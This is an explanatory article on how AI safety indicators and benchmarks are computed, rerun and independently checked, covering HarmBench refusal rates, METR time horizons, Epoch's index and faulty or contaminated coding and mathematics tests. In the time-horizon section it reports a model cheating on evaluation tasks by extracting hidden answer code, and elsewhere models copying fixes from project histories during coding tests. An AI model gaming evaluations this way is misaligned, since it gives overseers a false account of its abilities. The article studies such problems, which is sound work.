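# Public and Reproducible Metrics in AI Governance: What an AI Safety Indicator Must Disclose

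## What an AI safety indicator is and what it means to check one

An AI safety indicator is a measured quantity used as a sign of something that can't be measured directly, such as how safe a model is or how much AI research is now done by AI. Examples include the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the length of task it can finish on its own. The second measure is best known from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' evidence about risk. Developers publish many of their indicators in system cards, which report their tests of a model at release. Many developers also have a safety framework that commits them to particular safeguards once a model reaches particular levels of dangerous capability. Twelve leading companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety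 Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026).

Most people who read AI safety indicators had no part in producing them. A regulator or a customer can rely on an indicator only as far as somebody outside the company can check it, and "check" can mean several things.

### From a measurement to a claim

Compare three statements:

- "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench."
- Claude leads 26% of the AI research and development work at Anthropic.
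- The overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use the refusal rate on HarmBench as an example. HarmBench is a public set of about 400 prompts designed to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. To calculate the rate, someone sends the model the prompts, and a grader marks each answer as a refusal or not. To conclude that the model is safe enough to release, a reader must also accept, without evidence from the rate itself, that the prompts resemble what people with bad intentions will type, that the grader can tell a refusal from a half-hearted answer, and that a 6% failure rate is tolerable.

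The 26% comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the figure from internal work records, and that it rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. "Leads" is a level on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The figure itself describes how Anthropic works, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers such figures to a public that is weighing whether to slow frontier development. A reader who concludes from the 26% that development should slow, or need not, is also assuming something about how much AI-led research is too much.

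Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 rates the model's sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible." This is a conclusion, and the reader has to work backwards from it to the measurements. The report defines sabotage risk as catastrophic harm to which the model's own autonomous actions contribute significantly. This excludes harm from people who deliberately misuse the model, which a reader who sees only the words "very low" would probably miss. The measurements may also be in a different document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on an earlier finding of very low alignment risk for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic judges to be at least as capable overall.

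A governance claim is a statement that someone uses to justify a decision, such as a release. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive results from normative claims, which assert that a model is safe enough or a risk well enough controlled. Under their rule, a paper makes a normative claim if its abstract, conclusion or policy implications use a result to argue for a release, to place a model above or below a danger threshold, or to defend a safeguard as adequate. They wrote the rule for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but a reader can also apply it to a system card. A figure of 94% is descriptive in a table of results but normative in a paragraph explaining why the developer went ahead with a release, where the developer should tell the reader more, starting with why 94% is enough.

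A developer can get around this rule by printing the 94% under the heading "Safety" and leaving readers to draw the conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues partly anticipate this, because their definition of a safety claim also depends on what people will probably use a statement for, regardless of intent. This gives two tests, one based on the text and one on its likely use, which will sometimes disagree. The text-based test is easier to apply, but arguably also easier to evade.

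An indicator's construct, a term from psychological testing, is what the indicator is meant to represent, though a test may measure something else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls the construct the phenomenon, and separates it from the task that a benchmark sets and the metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

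A composite index combines many indicators into a single score or grade by weighting and adding them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case, HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford researchers that reports one average over five benchmarks, including HarmBench. A self-reported score is a number that an organisation produces and publishes about itself without an outside check. Anthropic's 26% is an example. A HarmBench score is also self-reported if a developer calculates it for its own model, even though the prompts are public, but not if HELM calculates it.

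### Recomputing, rerunning and measuring independently

An outsider who doubts the 94% can recompute it, rerun the test, or measure the same construct in her own way.

Recomputing a number means deriving it again from the published raw results and the published formula. Here, the raw results are a file with the grader's mark for every prompt, and the formula is the rule that turns those marks into a percentage, including whether a partial refusal counts and whether the developer dropped any prompts. Recomputing catches arithmetic errors, missing items and undisclosed weights. It takes little effort, and the match should be close. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) expects nearly bit-for-bit agreement in many cases.

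Even a small calculation should be published with its formula. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. This is the range of scores to expect with other, similar questions. The post does not name the formula. Wilson's formula for proportions gives that range, while the simpler approximation in most introductory textbooks gives 76% to 90%. An outsider who checked the result with the textbook formula would think it was wrong.

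Recomputing also takes the raw results as given. If the grader marked harmful answers as refusals, she will get 94% again.

Rerunning the test means carrying it out again on the same system and comparing the results. This requires much more information: the prompts, the exact version of the model, any standing instructions to it, settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), and the grader's instructions. If the grader is itself an AI model, ISED also calls for its version and prompt. The outsider also needs access to the model, which the developer may since have changed or withdrawn. A rerun can expose a lucky run, a setting that the developer reported wrongly, or raw results that the test never produced. Because models usually answer with some randomness, she should look for a score near 94% rather than exactly 94%. If the developer has not said how much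 the score varies from run to run, she cannot tell whether 91% confirms the reported score. She also cannot find faults in the prompts or marking rules by rerunning the test, because she is using the same ones.

Independent measurement measures the same construct with a different method and different data. The outsider writes her own harmful requests and marking rules. She doesn't need the developer's prompts, but she does need a clear statement of what the developer meant to measure. This check can best catch a fault in the test itself, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If her test gives 70%, HarmBench may be too easy, her own test may be poor, or the two tests may define harm differently and both be fine. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) raises this difficulty for reasoning benchmarks, and it applies equally to refusal. Agreement between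 tests can also mislead. In some of the paper's comparisons, tests that shared a design feature, such as the scoring method, ranked models more alike than tests that shared a concept.

The other two statements are hard to check for different reasons. Recomputing the 26% would require Anthropic's ratings of its own work, and rerunning the exercise would require the work records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside assessment of a related question. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives its headline finding as development around twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure measures speed and the 26% measures a share of work, so neither can confirm or refute the other. Nobody can recompute "very low risk", because it has no formula. An outsider can check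 the indicators behind it one at a time, but must then judge the argument that connects them.

Researchers have older words for these checks, but they are easy to confuse. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), results count as "reproduced" if a different team gets them with the same setup, which in computational work means the authors' own artefacts (their code, scripts and data). They count as "replicated" if a different team gets them with artefacts it developed completely independently. "Reproduced" therefore covers both recomputing and rerunning, while "replicated" comes closest to independent measurement. Until May 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round, and it left the badges on older papers unchanged. In the first version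 of *Artifact Review and Badging*, ACM acknowledged that repeating a result with the authors' own artefacts is a weak check, though an important first step.

The National Academies instead use "reproducibility" for checks with the same data and code, and "replicability" for checks with new data. Recomputing a figure is reproducibility in their sense. A rerun collects new answers from the model, so it is closer to their replicability, although the ACM would call it reproduction. When a company calls a figure "reproducible", the term is therefore ambiguous unless the company says which check it means.

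### Public is one property and reproducible is another

A number is public if anyone can read it, and reproducible if someone other than its maker can get the same number, given the materials. The HarmBench scores on HELM Safety are public, and they are reproducible at least in the sense that outsiders can recompute them, because HELM publishes the graders' score for every prompt and every model. Anthropic's 26% is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce it without the internal records.

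A number can also be reproducible without being public. For example, one government institute could share a set of cyberattack questions with a partner institute in confidence, and the partner could rerun the test and get the same score. The score has then been checked, even though the public sees neither it nor the questions. ISED accepts this kind of sharing with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need. Some numbers are neither public nor reproducible. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that even confidential review may not be feasible for live tests of whether a model helps people towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the developer also withholds the score, outsiders can't see the result or repeat the test.

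There are often good reasons for secrecy. ISED proposes that evaluators withhold dangerous content, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and a large part of any test set that developers might otherwise train on. Vishwarupe and colleagues would accept controlled disclosure in such cases, with weaker access supporting only weaker claims. A single document can also disclose some information and withhold the rest. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

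### Why a reproducible number can still be invalid

Suppose the outsider recomputes the 94%, reruns the test, and gets 94% both times. She now has good reason to believe that the developer reported its result honestly, but she has learned much less about whether the result measures a tendency to refuse harmful requests. That is a question of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can return the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure.

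BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure social bias, is probably an example of a reproducible score that measures something else. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. BBQ-accuracy's ranking was closer to those of the reasoning tests than to those of the other bias tests. Anyone who reruns it on the same models will presumably get much the same ranking, but that ranking seems to reflect something much like reasoning ability. The correlation is a reason to doubt the score's validity, though it does not prove the score invalid. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial models. In the same study, safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently.

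Stewart and colleagues looked for the same kind of problem in HarmBench by testing whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain how 81 AI models performed on it. They fitted several statistical models to four-fifths of the pass-or-fail results and tested how well each predicted the rest. If one tendency explained the results, a statistical model with one scale should predict about as well as one with several. But the best single-scale model had a prediction error of 0.322 (log-loss, where lower is better), compared with 0.258 for one with separate scales for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

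The analysis covered 398 prompts, of which 199 were direct requests, 99 were set inside a scenario and 100 were about copyright. On a simple pass-or-fail count, a model that provides copyrighted text whenever asked and refuses everything else scores 75%. The score is the same for a model that refuses every copyright and scenario prompt but complies with 100 of the direct requests, which include requests about cybercrime and weapons. A government deciding whether to allow a release would want to tell these two models apart, but it could not do so from the score alone.

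The finding is limited to this pool of models, and Stewart and colleagues allow that a blended score can still rank overall safety well enough for some purposes. On three of the other HELM Safety datasets, almost every model passes almost every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so even perfectly repeatable scores are of little help in identifying which model is safer.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Publishing detailed results at least lets other people check. Stewart and colleagues could analyse the HarmBench score only because HELM releases each model's result on every prompt, rather than just the averages.

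## Publishing the formula: how raw results become a reported number

METR's time horizon is a good example of how raw test results become a reported number, because METR publishes the formula, the code and the run data. Several outsiders have changed a step in the calculation to see how much the result changes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps a running list of its figures, defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. An agent here is a model plus the software that lets it run commands and work through many steps.

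In a two-hour horizon, the two hours describe how hard the task is. The name misleads people into thinking that the model works alone for two hours. When a model completes a two-hour task, it usually does so several times faster than a person would.

### From human hours to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours.

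Every task needs a length, which METR set for most tasks by timing skilled people and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks award partial marks, so METR sets a pass mark for them based on human performance. On the eight-hour research tasks, for example, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

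METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task of length *t*. Fitting finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a large family less weight, so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't dominate the result.

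The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. For *p* to be 0.8, the odds of success must be four to one, which requires *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*) = ln 4. Solving for *t* gives:

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the general formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*, *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). This works only with natural logarithms. Fitting the same curve with base-2 logarithms gives the same horizon but a different slope *β*, so anyone who publishes the slope also needs to state the base.

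### A worked example

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original set of tasks. Those two numbers are enough to recover the slope:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} = \frac{1.386}{2.371} \approx 0.58$$

With this slope, doubling the length of a task divides the model's odds of success by about 1.5. The curve predicts success on about 71% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 43% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. A reader who knows the formula can therefore redraw the whole curve from two reported figures.

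Estimates near the ends of the curve should be treated with caution. The same arithmetic gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which reflects the shape of the curve more than Claude's performance. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

The curve also averages over tasks with very different success rates. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate at the horizon therefore partly reflects differences between tasks.

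### Choices that move the number

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

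METR's standard rule is to mark such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The runs and the curve are the same in all three cases. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Even at the fastest trend METR has estimated, a doubling every 89 days, that difference represents over a year of progress.

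None of these rules is obviously right. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could do the task, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR treated none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

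METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. For an outsider to calculate all three figures, METR would need to publish the reviewers' decision on every run as well as the rule. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues mentioned cheating only in a footnote, where they said that it did not meaningfully affect their results.

The reported speed of progress depends on another choice, the years to include. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, fits a straight line, and converts the slope into a doubling time. When METR (2026) replaced its original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, it published doubling times for three periods:

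| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. All three rates come from the same method, but extending the last one for a year gives horizons nearly five times as long as extending the first. A short period is more relevant if progress has sped up, but it contains fewer models, so each one has more influence on the line. The 196-day figure for the newer suite also includes old values, which METR reused for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

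People who repeat a doubling time can easily leave out the period it covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling every four months to the original plot, but Kwa and colleagues originally estimated 207 days, or about seven months. Four months is closer to the later estimate for models since 2023.

The table also shows the effect of changing the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily game the task. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper even though the models themselves had not changed.

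METR's fitting code also contained a mistake until 3 March 2026. It penalized steep slopes, a common technique called regularization, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon was too long. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time.

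The doubling times in the table date from January, before this correction. The penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so the corrected trend is probably a little slower. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested different strengths of penalty and found that the trend hardly changed. That was a reasonable conclusion for the models of the time, but the penalty mattered more once models' horizons approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

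Other choices also affect horizons at the top of the suite. When METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's horizon, then about 12 hours, fell to 9 hours. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. A model can therefore get a longer 50% horizon by doing worse on easy tasks.

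METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents new evidence on capabilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, finding none of them useful. A task like this is closer to real research, but its result depends on who does the scoring, so it is harder for an outsider to repeat than a task with an automatic test.

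### Which checks are open to an outsider

Anyone can recompute a time horizon on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, because METR links to its analysis code and raw data from its page of current figures. People have already used them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) kept METR's general approach but allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more.

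Published details about the tasks also let critics find weaknesses that a correct recalculation would not reveal. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that were one to four hours long, the range in which leading models advanced during 2025. This criticism was possible because METR had published the length of each task.

ErnestScribbler suspects that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong. The public data was not enough to settle this, so ErnestScribbler asks METR for more data.

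Outsiders can't rerun the full test because METR keeps most tasks private to prevent developers from training on them, deliberately or by accident. Statements and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks: one of the 66 shortest software tasks, 28 of the 157 from a suite called HCAST, and all five from RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research. Outsiders could rerun those 34, but they aren't a fair sample. When METR excluded them from its calculation for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

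Most of that drop came from the RE-Bench tasks, so a handful of tasks can evidently move a horizon by hours. METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of problem. Training on the public tasks could also have explained the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

Anyone willing to build a test can measure time horizons independently. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different benchmark from METR's, with human times estimated by a language model, and found that horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. The post compares this with METR's seven months, but METR's figure for models since 2023, a little over four months, covers a more similar period. The agreement on either comparison gives some support to the trend, but it is little help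 in determining whether a particular model has a horizon of five hours or ten, because that depends on each test's tasks and on whose completion times are used.

### A formula that learns difficulty from the models

METR needs people to tell it how hard a task is. Epoch AI's index of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, does without them. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, using a similar S-shaped curve:

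$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch knows only the scores, so it must estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. A benchmark counts as hard if able models do badly on it, and a model counts as able if it does well on hard benchmarks. This circularity is less of a problem if enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Exam designers use the same idea, known as item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different exams.

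This method lets Epoch compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch also avoids having to choose a weight for each benchmark by hand, which the makers of many composite indices do. But adding a new model can change an old model's score.

In a simple example, all the slopes are one, model P has taken only benchmark X, and model Q has taken only benchmark Y. Only model R has taken both, scoring 73% on X and 50% on Y. On this scale, 73% is one unit above 50%, so Y appears to be one unit harder than X. A new model then scores 95% on X and 50% on Y, which suggests a gap of about three units. A simple fit averages the two gaps, so the estimated gap rises from one unit to two. P therefore falls by one unit relative to Q, although neither was retested.

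The revised score may well be better, because it uses more evidence. But anyone who quoted P's old score has a number that no longer matches the index. METR's horizons don't have this problem, because METR fits each model separately, so an old horizon changes only if METR changes the tasks, the human times, the runs or the calculation.

The scale of the index is also a convention. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score, so Epoch has to choose a scale. Other people can fit their own versions of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version in its November study of the company. Points on two versions are comparable only if someone has put them on the same scale.

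Fithian's analysis is a reason to be cautious about treating an hour as a more solid unit than an index point. He let the data determine how human time translates into difficulty for an AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, at about 40, so most of that increase was in the range where difficulty hardly rises.

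### What a published formula must contain

The publisher has to state the unit, population, exclusions, treatment of failures, uncertainty and history of changes along with the equation, because no one could have reproduced the figures above from the equation alone.

A reported time horizon must specify whose working time it measures. Kwa and colleagues gave some real issues from METR's code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

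The population covers the tasks, the people and the models. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and METR expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ greatly. METR also warns against treating its list of models as a full record of the most capable ones, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon.

Exclusions and failures need the same care for human attempts as for AI attempts. METR counts a model's failures against it but leaves failed human attempts out when it calculates task lengths. Kwa and colleagues defend this by arguing that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early. When they calculated a horizon for the people in the same way as for the models, it came to about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to 8 hours per task. ErnestScribbler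 found that accounting for the failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Either treatment is defensible, but a reader who compares a model's horizon with a human working day needs to know which one the publisher used.

A confidence interval should come with a list of the errors it covers. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples of task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.6 this gave a range of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. The range allows for an unlucky selection of tasks but treats each task's length as exact. METR's analysis suggests that the time one person takes is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. Estimates matter most for the longest tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours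 or more in Time Horizon 1.1.

In ErnestScribbler's analysis, adding this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%, because random errors partly cancel. If the times are all wrong in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR's (2026) note on the method's limitations doesn't give this factor, but its writer, one of the original paper's main authors, thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

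The change log is the easiest item to provide. METR keeps a dated list of updates, and in the entry for 3 March 2026 it reported correcting a regularization mistake. The entry omits the size of the change, which METR explained in a separate post later that month. The Time Horizon 1.1 release is a better example because it includes a table of old and new values with their confidence intervals. An index like Epoch's needs an entry for each new fit, because any old score may have changed. A company or regulator that sets a threshold in hours or index points should also name the version of the metric. Otherwise a model could cross the threshold, or drop back below it, because of a correction to the code.

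## Test tasks, settings and graders: what a rerun needs

Even if METR published all of its tasks, an outsider rerunning the test would have to give the model the same tools, number of attempts and safeguards, and grade its answers the same way. Changing any of these can move a score by tens of percentage points.

### Publish the tasks or hide them

Publishing test tasks lets other people find mistakes in them, but it also puts the tasks on the internet, where developers collect training data. A model that has seen a task in training may recall the answer instead of working it out, which is called contamination. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping a held-out set of secret tasks, but then few people can check those tasks for mistakes.

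SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, is entirely public. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each one pairs a bug report or feature request with the code change that the project accepted. The model is given the report and the old code and writes a change, which must pass tests it isn't shown. OpenAI built this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier benchmark, and had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates.

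In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. In 59.4% of the 138, faults in the tests or the description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve. Most often, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test fails every solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names. Another problem has tests for three bugs but a description of only one.

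The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The number of faulty problems could well be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Those are unlikely to have tests that reject correct answers, but they could have tests that accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures won't find.

If all 82 problems were impossible, a model could score at most 84% on skill alone. The best score was already 80.9%. OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled which release of the software had introduced the parameter.

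OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set, with 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. All three models could reproduce the accepted fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to produce the fix and the line numbers it changed. OpenAI does not give the share of problems that each model had memorised, so a reader can't correct a model's score for contamination.

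OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It is a harder set of 1,865 similarly sourced tasks, which Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro* splits into 731 public, 858 held out and 276 private. OpenAI later audited the public tasks too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working from AI agents' reports judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. It did not review the other 445 tasks as closely, so either count may be too low.

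The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept an incomplete fix, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, a model needs at least 14 percentage points from those tasks to score 80.3%. Models must therefore have also passed some tasks that were too strict or too vague, whether by a good guess, by memory or by finding the answer.

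There is evidence that models looked up answers instead of working them out. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In a study by the coding-tool maker Cursor, reported on a software company's blog (Hyrax, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with access to that history and the web, but 73.0% when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access. Hiding the tasks from training would not have prevented this, because the model was looking things up during the test.

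An ordinary rerun would not have exposed it either. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro to check its own set-up. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware, which can affect coding scores. The rerun was successful, but it confirmed results on a test that OpenAI no longer trusts.

Because the 731 tasks were public, outsiders could find the faults independently. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, criticised the choice. One contributor to the discussion later reported a full audit in which 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. This is broadly consistent with OpenAI's figures, which also count tasks that are too easy to pass. The contributor raised the problem with the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

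Public prompts have allowed similar scrutiny of safety tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had published as a test of whether models break providers' usage policies. One request in the "adult content" category is for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven are borderline and two are harmless. Chu and colleagues had interpreted a success rate of over 80% for attacks in this category as a sign of weak safeguards, and nobody could have disputed that interpretation from the percentage alone.

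### Who finds the mistakes in a secret test?

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, which take specialists hours or days to solve. Only 12 of the problems are public, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has seen most of the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which predates a major revision of the benchmark in June 2026, reports that OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest group, OpenAI had both the problem and the solution for 28 of the 48 unpublished problems.

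This arrangement gives outsiders an indirect check for contamination. If OpenAI's models had trained on the problems, they should do better on the ones that OpenAI had. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it didn't, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems where OpenAI had the solutions and 42% where it didn't, but Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

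The check is useful but weak. Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so a modest advantage would be hard to detect, and in Tiers 1 to 3 OpenAI had the text of every problem and lacked only some solutions. The answer to a secret problem may also already be public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

Secrecy also left the search for errors mostly to Epoch. At the original release, Epoch put the share of faulty problems at 7%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final count in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) was 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original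 350.

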